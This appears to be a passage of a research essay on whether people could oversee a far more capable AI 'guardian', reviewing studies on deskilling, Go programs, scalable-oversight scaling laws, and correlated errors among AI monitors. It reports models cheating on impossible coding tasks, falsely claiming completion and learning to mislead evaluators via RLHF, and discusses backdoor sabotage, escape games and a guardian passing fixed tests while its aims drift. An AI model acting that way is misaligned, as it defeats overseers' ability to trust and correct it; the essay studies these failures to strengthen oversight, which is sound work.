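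If the doctors did miss more, they may have been trying less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were making less effort. The difference between lost effort and lost skill would matter once people learned that a guardian had failed, because they could start paying attention again that day but might need years to rebuild a skill. Until they learned of the failure, they would have no reason to do either.

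### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. The Polish figures in the table are for adenomas instead, so figures can be compared only within a row.

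| Study | Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after it was introduced or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Polyp detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range is consistent with a moderate loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%. The measure would miss a decline in finding the smallest polyps. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. If so, the study provides little evidence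 about how reliance affects experts.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline could therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline over those three years, and the doctors who started with the highest rates improved. But doctors can learn a lot in three years of ordinary work, which could hide a modest loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study, which ran for three and a half years.

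None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, which would have separated the effect of AI from the effects of changes in patients and doctors' ordinary experience. Together, they make it doubtful that a few months of AI assistance reliably weakens an expert's ability to detect problems. They don't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one after decades.

### Pilots and accountants

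Pilots have long used automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested airline pilots at different levels of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the study put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that some of their flying skills remained relatively intact, but they had lost proficiency in mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

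This pattern is worrying for oversight because checking a guardian would mostly require keeping track of a situation, recalling how things should work and noticing discrepancies, which is more like navigating than holding an aircraft steady. But the researchers tested only 16 pilots, after years of automated flying, and had no earlier scores for comparison.

Long experience also doesn't seem to preserve a skill by itself. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. This is a correlation, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a guardian's overseers couldn't rely only on what they had learned at the start of their careers.

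The longest exposure in these studies was among accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes this research, which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published in 2018. When the accountants lost access to the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had presumably once been able to do the work, and a decade is much closer than three months to the timescale of a guardian.

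### Skills people never learn

The doctors, pilots and accountants had learned their work before they were tested without help. Most people under a long-lived guardian would never have learned the work, so the relevant evidence for them comes from people who are still learning a skill.

Lenharo also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to checking a machine's work.

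*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI didn't save a significant amount of time, and that engineers who delegated the work to it scored lowest. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%, about as well as the group without AI. Asking questions may protect learning, or people who wanted to understand the code may have been more likely to ask them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because access to the AI was randomly assigned but the engineers chose how to use it.

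The same difficulty arises in a larger set of experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In one experiment, 585 people practiced fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that had the answers. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and gave everybody three more problems. People who had practiced with AI solved 71% of them, while the others solved 77%.

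Most of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. This last group had much the same practice as the people without AI but scored 12 points higher, so the people who used the AI differently probably differed to begin with, although they scored similarly on an easy pretest.

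It also isn't clear that the AI group had become less able. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and in an earlier version of the experiment the AI group skipped more of the final problems than the control group did. Liu and colleagues see this loss of persistence as harmful in itself, since people who give up early don't learn. But some people may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant after using it for 10 to 15 minutes.

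A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, provides stronger evidence because it varied the kind of help. In fall 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practiced with only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot, and some had a version with safeguards designed to guide their learning. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice but scored 17% lower than the textbook group on a later exam without AI. The safeguards largely removed this harm. Because the students did not choose between the two chatbots, the difference in harm is much easier to attribute to how the chatbot helped.

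Some evidence suggests that such effects last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study had no random assignment, so it depends on the assumption that early adopters would otherwise have developed like later adopters.

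Those students' homework marks would have misled their teachers. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people's performance with AI systematically overstated what they could do alone afterwards. People under a guardian could also overestimate their inspectors' skill if they tested them with the guardian's tools switched on.

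AI can also help learners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could easily account for the difference.

### Go after AlphaGo

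Professional Go is the clearest case of experts improving after a machine overtook them. In Go, two players place stones on a board in turn to surround territory. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 a program stronger than any human became available to the public.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players between 2015 and 2019. It used a Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move available. Before the public release of AI Go programs, the average move reduced that chance by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average reduction was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of 30.5%. Professionals may not use a program during a match, so they must have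 been playing better themselves. Players at every level improved, and younger ones improved more.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. Move quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Memorization can't fully explain the rise, because moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by the 21st move 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also improved on moves that differed from the AI program's choice, and on replies to moves the program would not have chosen.

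Neither study had a comparison group of professionals who went without AI, so other changes after 2016 could have contributed. Choi and colleagues cite a study of chess by Gaessler and Piezunka that comes closer to an experiment, because Western European players had access to chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Weaker players who had few chances to train benefited from the computers, but those machines were not yet as good as the best humans.

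A third Go study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence increased after AlphaGo, which suggests that players had learned to tolerate more complexity. But the increase began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started it. In evenly balanced games, human error rates also rise steadily through the late middle of the game, while those of tournament programs appear to stay low. Professionals may have learned from programs to play positions that people still handle worse than programs do. If people learned from a guardian in a similar way, they could become more capable while their society became harder for them to check.

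### What may separate the cases

Go players still make every move themselves, whereas the accountants had let a system do their routine work for a decade and many of the students had asked a chatbot for answers. Continued practice plausibly explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The Polish doctors also continued to do examinations without AI, so if their decline was real, regular practice did not prevent it.

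Go players also get unusually good feedback. A program can show them within seconds how much each move hurt their position, and they can try alternatives until they understand why. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually hears nothing unless the patient develops cancer years later. The guardian's inspectors could be in the doctor's position, since many of the decisions they approved would have no visible consequences for a long time. The guardian could give them faster feedback, but they would then be learning its view of which decisions were mistakes.

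Go professionals have a strong reason to improve, because they lose games and income if their rivals learn more from the programs than they do. Participants in the fractions experiment had no comparable reason to try. Inspectors who never found anything wrong might be more like those participants than like Go professionals, unless someone paid or honored them for catching planted errors.

Access to the machine's reasoning seems helpful but not essential. Choi and colleagues note that Go programs don't explain why a move is better, and players still improved by comparing their choices with the program's. But Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises, in which people made better independent decisions after seeing explanations that contrasted options than after seeing one-sided ones. The engineers who asked about concepts also did relatively well.

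Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in the same task, so we can only guess which matters most. The Turkish experiment comes closest, because it gave two groups the same subject and exam but changed how the chatbot helped. It suggests that a system's design can affect how much its users learn. A guardian could be designed to help people learn, but they would have to accept slower and less convenient help.

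### Better play is not better checking

Go professionals have become better at choosing moves, but a guardian's overseers would need to recognize when its choices were wrong. The studies of Go can't measure this, because they treat the program's evaluation as the correct answer. A player who copied the program perfectly would get a perfect score and never catch one of its mistakes. If the program misjudged a position and the player judged it correctly, the score would count the player's judgment as an error.

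This resembles the fuel gauge that Roxanne checked against itself, except that Go provides an independent check, because the rules of the game decide who wins. Choi and colleagues found that players who made higher-rated moves also won more. So the programs' evaluations are good on average, but this doesn't show that professionals can recognize when those evaluations are wrong. Strong Go programs do have exploitable flaws, and many of a guardian's decisions would have no final score to check them against.

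Simply disagreeing with the machine would be a poor alarm. In the games that Shin and colleagues studied, about 60% of human moves differed from the program's first choice. Suppose a professional reviews 100,000 of a program's moves, of which 100 are mistakes, and would have played differently in 90% of the faulty cases and 60% of the sound ones. The professional's sensitivity is then

d′ = z(90%) − z(60%) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

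This is well above chance, but the professional would object to 90 mistakes and 59,940 sound moves, so only about one objection in 667 would be correct. Training with the program would probably reduce the false alarms, because the professional would agree with more of its sound moves. It could also make the professional agree with more of its mistakes. Whether d′ would rise or fall depends on which effect is larger, and the published results on Go are compatible with either.

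### A test that would bear on the question

Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that came closer to measuring the skill of checking. People worked with an AI to judge whether claims were true. The AI made them more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group without AI, so fatigue or harder claims could also explain the decline.

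Trattner proposes an experiment that would provide the missing comparison. It would randomly assign people to practice checking claims with an AI that gives its verdict first, with an AI that shows evidence and waits for their own judgment, with no AI, or not at all. Some time later, everyone would check new claims without AI. The result, which Trattner calls the epistemic transfer effect, is

effect = later accuracy after practice with AI − later accuracy after the comparison activity

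Suppose people who practiced with AI later scored 70%, people who practiced alone scored 75%, and people who did not practice scored 60%. Those who practiced with AI would have learned something, since they scored 10 points higher than people who did not practice, but they would have learned less than by practicing alone, which led to scores 5 points higher than theirs. A report that compared them only with people who did not practice could make the AI look beneficial, while one that compared them only with people who practiced alone could make it look harmful.

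A test relevant to a guardian would have to use mistakes made by a system stronger than the people checking it. Go would be a good place to start. Researchers could collect positions in which a strong program chose a losing move, confirm the mistakes by playing the positions out or using very different programs, and mix them with positions in which its choice was sound. Professional players would then judge which choices were wrong. Unlike the existing studies, this would measure both how often people catch the program's own errors and how often they mistake its sound moves for errors.

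The most informative comparison would be between professionals who had trained with that program and equally strong players who had learned elsewhere. If both groups were equally good at spotting other programs' mistakes, but the first group missed more mistakes by the program they had trained with, the cause would be errors they shared with it, not a loss of skill. More practice with the same program would then help little, and people would need some inspectors who had learned elsewhere.

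## Which failures a much weaker observer could notice

Good training, and some inspectors who had learned elsewhere, might preserve people's skill at checking the guardian, but the guardian would still be far more capable than any human. Whether human skill would be enough depends heavily on the kind of failure. Anyone can see that a dam has burst, but even the best inspectors might miss a subtle misreading of the guardian's mandate.

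### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight breaks down as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which one model, the overseer, tries to catch or stop another. They described the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict a player's score from the difference between two ratings:

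overseer's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer can expect to win half the time when the gap is zero, about 9% of the time (1 in 11) when it is 400 points, and about 1% of the time when it is 800 points.

These figures apply to skill at the game itself. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then estimated how much each side's skill at a game improves as general ability rises.

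In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks one. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify a secret enemy among its members. In Backdoor Code, one AI hides a malfunction in a program that the overseer then inspects. In Wargames, a role-played story, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third AI decides what happens.

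| Game | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability | What greater general ability improved |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judging, but not arguing |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Detection more than deception |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Sabotage more than inspection |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitoring, but not escaping |

The Debate result is hardly better than the others, because a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, and the Debate rate levels off at about 50%.

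Oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and the method helps only if the oversight game favors overseers. Suppose the final system is 800 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, but the game gives overseers a 600-point advantage against opponents of equal general ability. Overseeing the final system directly leaves the first overseer 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of success. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and has a 91% chance, which gives 68% overall. Without the 600-point advantage, the direct attempt has a 1% chance and the four steps have 0.3%.

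If a guardian periodically replaced itself with a stronger version, its overseers would have to check for failures again each time. If each replacement carried a 1% chance of a failure that they missed, the chance that they had missed none would fall to about half after 69 replacements. If the chance were 10%, that would take about seven replacements.

The percentages in the table are weak evidence about people and a guardian. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. No humans took part, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to. Wargames also tests whether a monitor can prevent an escape, which is harder than noticing one.

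In Backdoor Code, the overseer won by default whenever its opponent failed to produce a working backdoor, and stronger models produced working ones more often. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models, so the 10.0% doesn't show that intelligence makes sabotage harder to see.

In some tasks, greater ability also stops helping beyond a certain point. A person who knows tic-tac-toe can hold a superintelligent player to a draw. Engels and colleagues found the same in a simple counting game, where models that had discovered the winning strategy gained nothing from further general ability. Freivalds' test and machine-checked proofs likewise let a weak checker succeed however capable the other side is.

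Later research has not yet settled how far such methods would reach. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) draws on this work to ask whether stronger models exploit the limits of weaker supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using these methods in production.

A checker can also be so weak that the answers it approves are less often right than the ones it challenges. In an experiment in *Trust but Verify* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Sonnet was right on 15.2% of the questions where Haiku raised no serious challenge and on about 22% of the others. The figures imply that Haiku challenged about 67% of the wrong answers and 77% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of roughly −0.3.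 It challenged answers it partly recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. When a much stronger checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned GPT-5.5, the unchallenged answers were 27.9 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Human inspectors could repeat Haiku's mistake if they questioned the guardian closely about familiar matters and approved whatever they could not evaluate.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

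The kind of task may matter as much as the gap in ability. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan to have AI agents do the research that would make later AIs safe. It distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success that a fuzzy task lacks, and experts reliably agree on the answer.

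Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can recognize one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging what a set of experiments implies about an AI's behavior in situations that nobody can safely test.

People under a guardian could tell clearly whether a granary was full, but they would have to rely on judgment to decide whether the guardian still understood "dangerous technology" as its founders did, and they might get it wrong in the same direction for generations.

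Scientists have made shared mistakes like this before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Being wrong did little harm while they kept testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. People could still correct a guardian's mistakes about drugs or crops by trial and error, but they might not be able to correct a mistake about its aims that way.

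### Why the remaining errors may be the hardest to see

Bowkis and colleagues also explain why errors in research done by AIs may be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs also make mistakes that reviewers might not think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. The volume of research could push reviewers to hurry, and some of the arguments may use concepts that no human can follow. The findings may also share errors, in which case ten reassuring papers would provide much less evidence than they seem to.

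Correcting the visible errors could greatly reduce the share of remaining errors that people catch, even if they lost no skill. Suppose a guardian's work contains 100 errors that reviewers have a 90% chance of catching and 100 that they have a 10% chance of catching. The first review finds half of them, and the guardian corrects those. Of the 100 that remain, 90 are the difficult kind, so an equally skilled second review finds only 18%. People might conclude from the drop in discoveries that hardly any errors were left.

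*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports the point about approval with an experiment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. When human evaluators judged answers from a model trained this way, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

More recent studies using AI judges found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models and found that the most accurate tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference came mainly from their wrong answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong answers passed fixed tests more often. When a test gave a score, resetting the pass mark for each model removed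 the effect. But to set the right pass mark for a guardian, people would first need a sample of its work that they knew how to grade.

Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned with future errors, which they expect to become harder to catch as AIs take on work that is harder to verify. Many current errors are crude. The paper cites developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. A guardian not trained on human approval would avoid one source of hidden errors, but its reasoning might still be too alien for people to check.

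### What people overlook

People also miss errors they are able to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect made the automatic checks fail, participants readily identified the faulty work. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect and were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. If a guardian failed without triggering any alarm, inspectors would likewise have no prompt to look harder.

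Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew less than the system they were checking. The 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language after talking to an AI that they knew was usually right. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and the participants' answers were right 71% of the time. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong, and their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. If each rejection counts as an alarm, their d′ was about 0.6.

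Even that may overstate their skill at catching errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI itself supported the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. A more capable system would probably contradict itself less. Participants who first read arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

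Better evidence can partly make up for an observer's lack of ability. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in research produced by AI systems. Audits based only on the finished manuscript were 53.7% accurate, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with records of how the systems had done the work. Inspectors who could see a guardian's working records might therefore catch failures that cleverer people would miss if they read only its reports.

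But omissions are hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and all of them together found 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors, and training helped little. People could make some of a guardian's omissions easier to spot by deciding in advance what every report must contain, so that an inspector would only have to notice a blank space.

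*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 73 experienced users rated the most severe failures of AI agents as the hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure considered it more noticeable than those who had not. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring detection, and people who had overlooked a failure would not know that they had experienced it. If experience does help people notice failures, they would gain little of it under a guardian that seldom failed.

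### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

People overlooked a serious flaw in Go programs for years and then understood it quickly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human.

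The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often failed to detect the danger until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program could keep predicting a win many moves after its position had become hopeless. A guardian with a similar blind spot could report that all was well long after it was too late, without intending to deceive anyone.

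Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before the attacker did. People could then learn the method from records of the attacker's games. A co-author who is a Go expert did so and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other people used the method against other leading programs.

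Developers then tried to fix the flaw, and by 2024 they had made it harder to exploit but had not removed it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training, which its developers had already done; nine rounds of alternating attack and defense; and a different type of neural network. The first two defenses worked well against attacks that the programs had already faced. But newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs, respectively, though the first two attacks worked less well when the programs searched further ahead.

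Most of the reliable new attacks still used a ring, with different shapes inside it. Humans found the differences subtle and the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs could learn to stop one version and still lose to the next. Amateurs easily learn to recognize the ring, so in this respect these weaker players had a more general understanding than the superhuman programs.

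Finding a flaw therefore requires different abilities from understanding one that somebody has pointed out. Years of ordinary use didn't expose the ring, probably in part because such shapes are rare in normal games. Exposing it took a program that could play an enormous number of games and keep whatever worked, but a person with some knowledge of Go could then understand it from game records.

This is encouraging for people under a guardian, because they might not need to outthink it if they had a tool that could search for its flaws. But they would need a copy of the guardian that they could test without interference, enough computing power to test it thoroughly, and a clear criterion for failure. Nobody could dispute that KataGo had lost the game, but if a search tool reported that the guardian had misread its mandate, people would have to make a fuzzy judgment about whether the report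 was right, as they did with the AI auditors in Christiano's story that always found a problem.

### Signs of a guardian's failure

The table applies these findings to the four kinds of guardian failure. It assumes that people have kept their skills and have some records and instruments that the guardian does not control. Capture and corruption belong to the same kind but have separate rows because they would leave different signs. The timings are estimates, since nobody has observed any of these failures in a guardian.

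| Failure | What would show | To whom | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in one domain | Results that contradict the guardian's predictions, such as deaths from a drug it had rated safe | Anyone, if the harm is obvious; specialists with patient records, if it is subtle | Often months or years before the harm is widespread; perhaps only with the first cases if it has wrongly cleared a pathogen |
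| Drifting aims | Decisions that differ from earlier ones in similar cases | People who compare decisions made decades apart | Possibly generations before disaster, but probably with long disputes over whether the change was justified |
| Aims that were wrong from the start and hidden | Perhaps a slip during tests; probably nothing in everyday conduct | Testers with a copy of the system and a tool that searches for flaws | Before the guardian takes power, or not until it acts |
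| Capture by a person or group | Unexplained wealth, privileges or exemptions from rules | People who lose by it, and anyone who can trace who gains | Soon after the captors start using their power for gain; perhaps never if they want only destruction |
| Corrupted sensors or records | Reports that conflict with direct observation or older instruments | People on the spot | As soon as somebody makes the comparison, which may be too late |

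Ordinary people could notice more of these failures than one might expect given the gap in intelligence, because most of the signs are visible results. But some of the harm has usually happened by the time those results appear.

Drift would leave the most time for a warning, but people would have to agree that it was happening. The founders could make this easier by writing down, before the guardian took power, how it should decide several hundred specific cases. One case might ask whether a school may own equipment that can copy DNA. Later generations could put some of the cases to the guardian every few years and compare its answers with the founders'. A different answer would be easy to spot, although people would still have to judge whether it reflected drift or a change in the world. They would also have to keep the founders' answers secret from the guardian, or it could give the expected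 answers while its other decisions drifted.

The same test would do little to expose a guardian that had concealed its aims from the start. If it understood what the founders wanted, it could answer every case correctly without sharing their goals.

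## Whether checkers supplied or influenced by the guardian count as independent

Any one test might fail to show that the guardian had gone wrong, so people could use many checkers. How much this would help depends on whether the checkers tend to miss the same failures.

Suppose ten monitors watch the guardian, and each misses a failure with a probability of 0.1. If their misses are independent, all ten miss it with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same data feed, and that in 5% of failures a fault in the feed blinds every monitor. Each still misses 10% of failures overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of them when the feed is working. The chance that all ten miss is then

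0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is 500 million times higher than before. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same record in both cases. The guardian's stored copies have the same weakness, since a majority vote fails if one event damages most of them.

The table extends the example, with the added assumption that every checker raises false alarms in 5% of sound cases, independently of the others. The outsider misses half of all failures, whether or not the feed is working.

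| Checkers | Failures that all of them miss | Sound cases with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Two monitors | 5.3% | 10% |
| Ten monitors | 5.0% | 40% |
| Twenty monitors | 5.0% | 64% |
| Ten monitors and one outsider | 2.5% | 43% |

Monitors beyond the second add almost nothing except false alarms. The outsider is much less reliable than any of the monitors, but it halves the risk because it can detect failures that the feed hides from them. Its record on those failures matters more than its overall record. If it missed half of all failures but 90% of the hidden ones, it would reduce the share that everyone misses only to 4.5%.

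### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

Many of a guardian's monitors would probably be AI systems, and researchers have measured how often today's AI models make the same mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An older measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

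similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This may partly be because capable models fail mainly on the hardest questions, which are hard for all of them. Whatever the reason, a panel of such models would have the same blind spots.

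Similarity also affects how AI models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The bias extended beyond models from the same developer, so choosing a judge from a different developer would not be enough to remove it.

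Two models might give the same wrong answer even though their internal workings differ. If so, people might get more independent evidence by examining the models' internal states than by reading their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models whose internal workings are public. They gave pairs of models the same claims and recorded how often both accepted a false one, which they call false agreement. They compared the models' answers with the output of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal state whether a claim is true.

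False agreement depends on how often each checker is wrong and on how closely their errors are correlated:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and r is the correlation between their errors. As in Ghanem's formula, the first term is the value if the errors were independent, and the second is the covariance.

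| What the checker reads | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Internal states | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because Gorbett and colleagues trained them on claims labeled true or false but did not train the models this way before collecting their answers. People under a guardian could train probes on claims they were able to grade, but they would most need the probes for claims they could not grade themselves.

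Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, didn't help much either. It reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The mediocre outsider in the first example halved the risk because its misses were completely unrelated to the feed, and a model from another family is far less independent than that.

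Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the value of a large panel. If ten monitors with a 10% miss rate had errors correlated at 0.28, and a single common cause produced the whole correlation, all ten would miss about 3% of failures. That is 300 million times the figure for independent monitors. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. A standard statistical formula shows how this can happen:

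independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2. With a thousand judges it is still less than 2.3.

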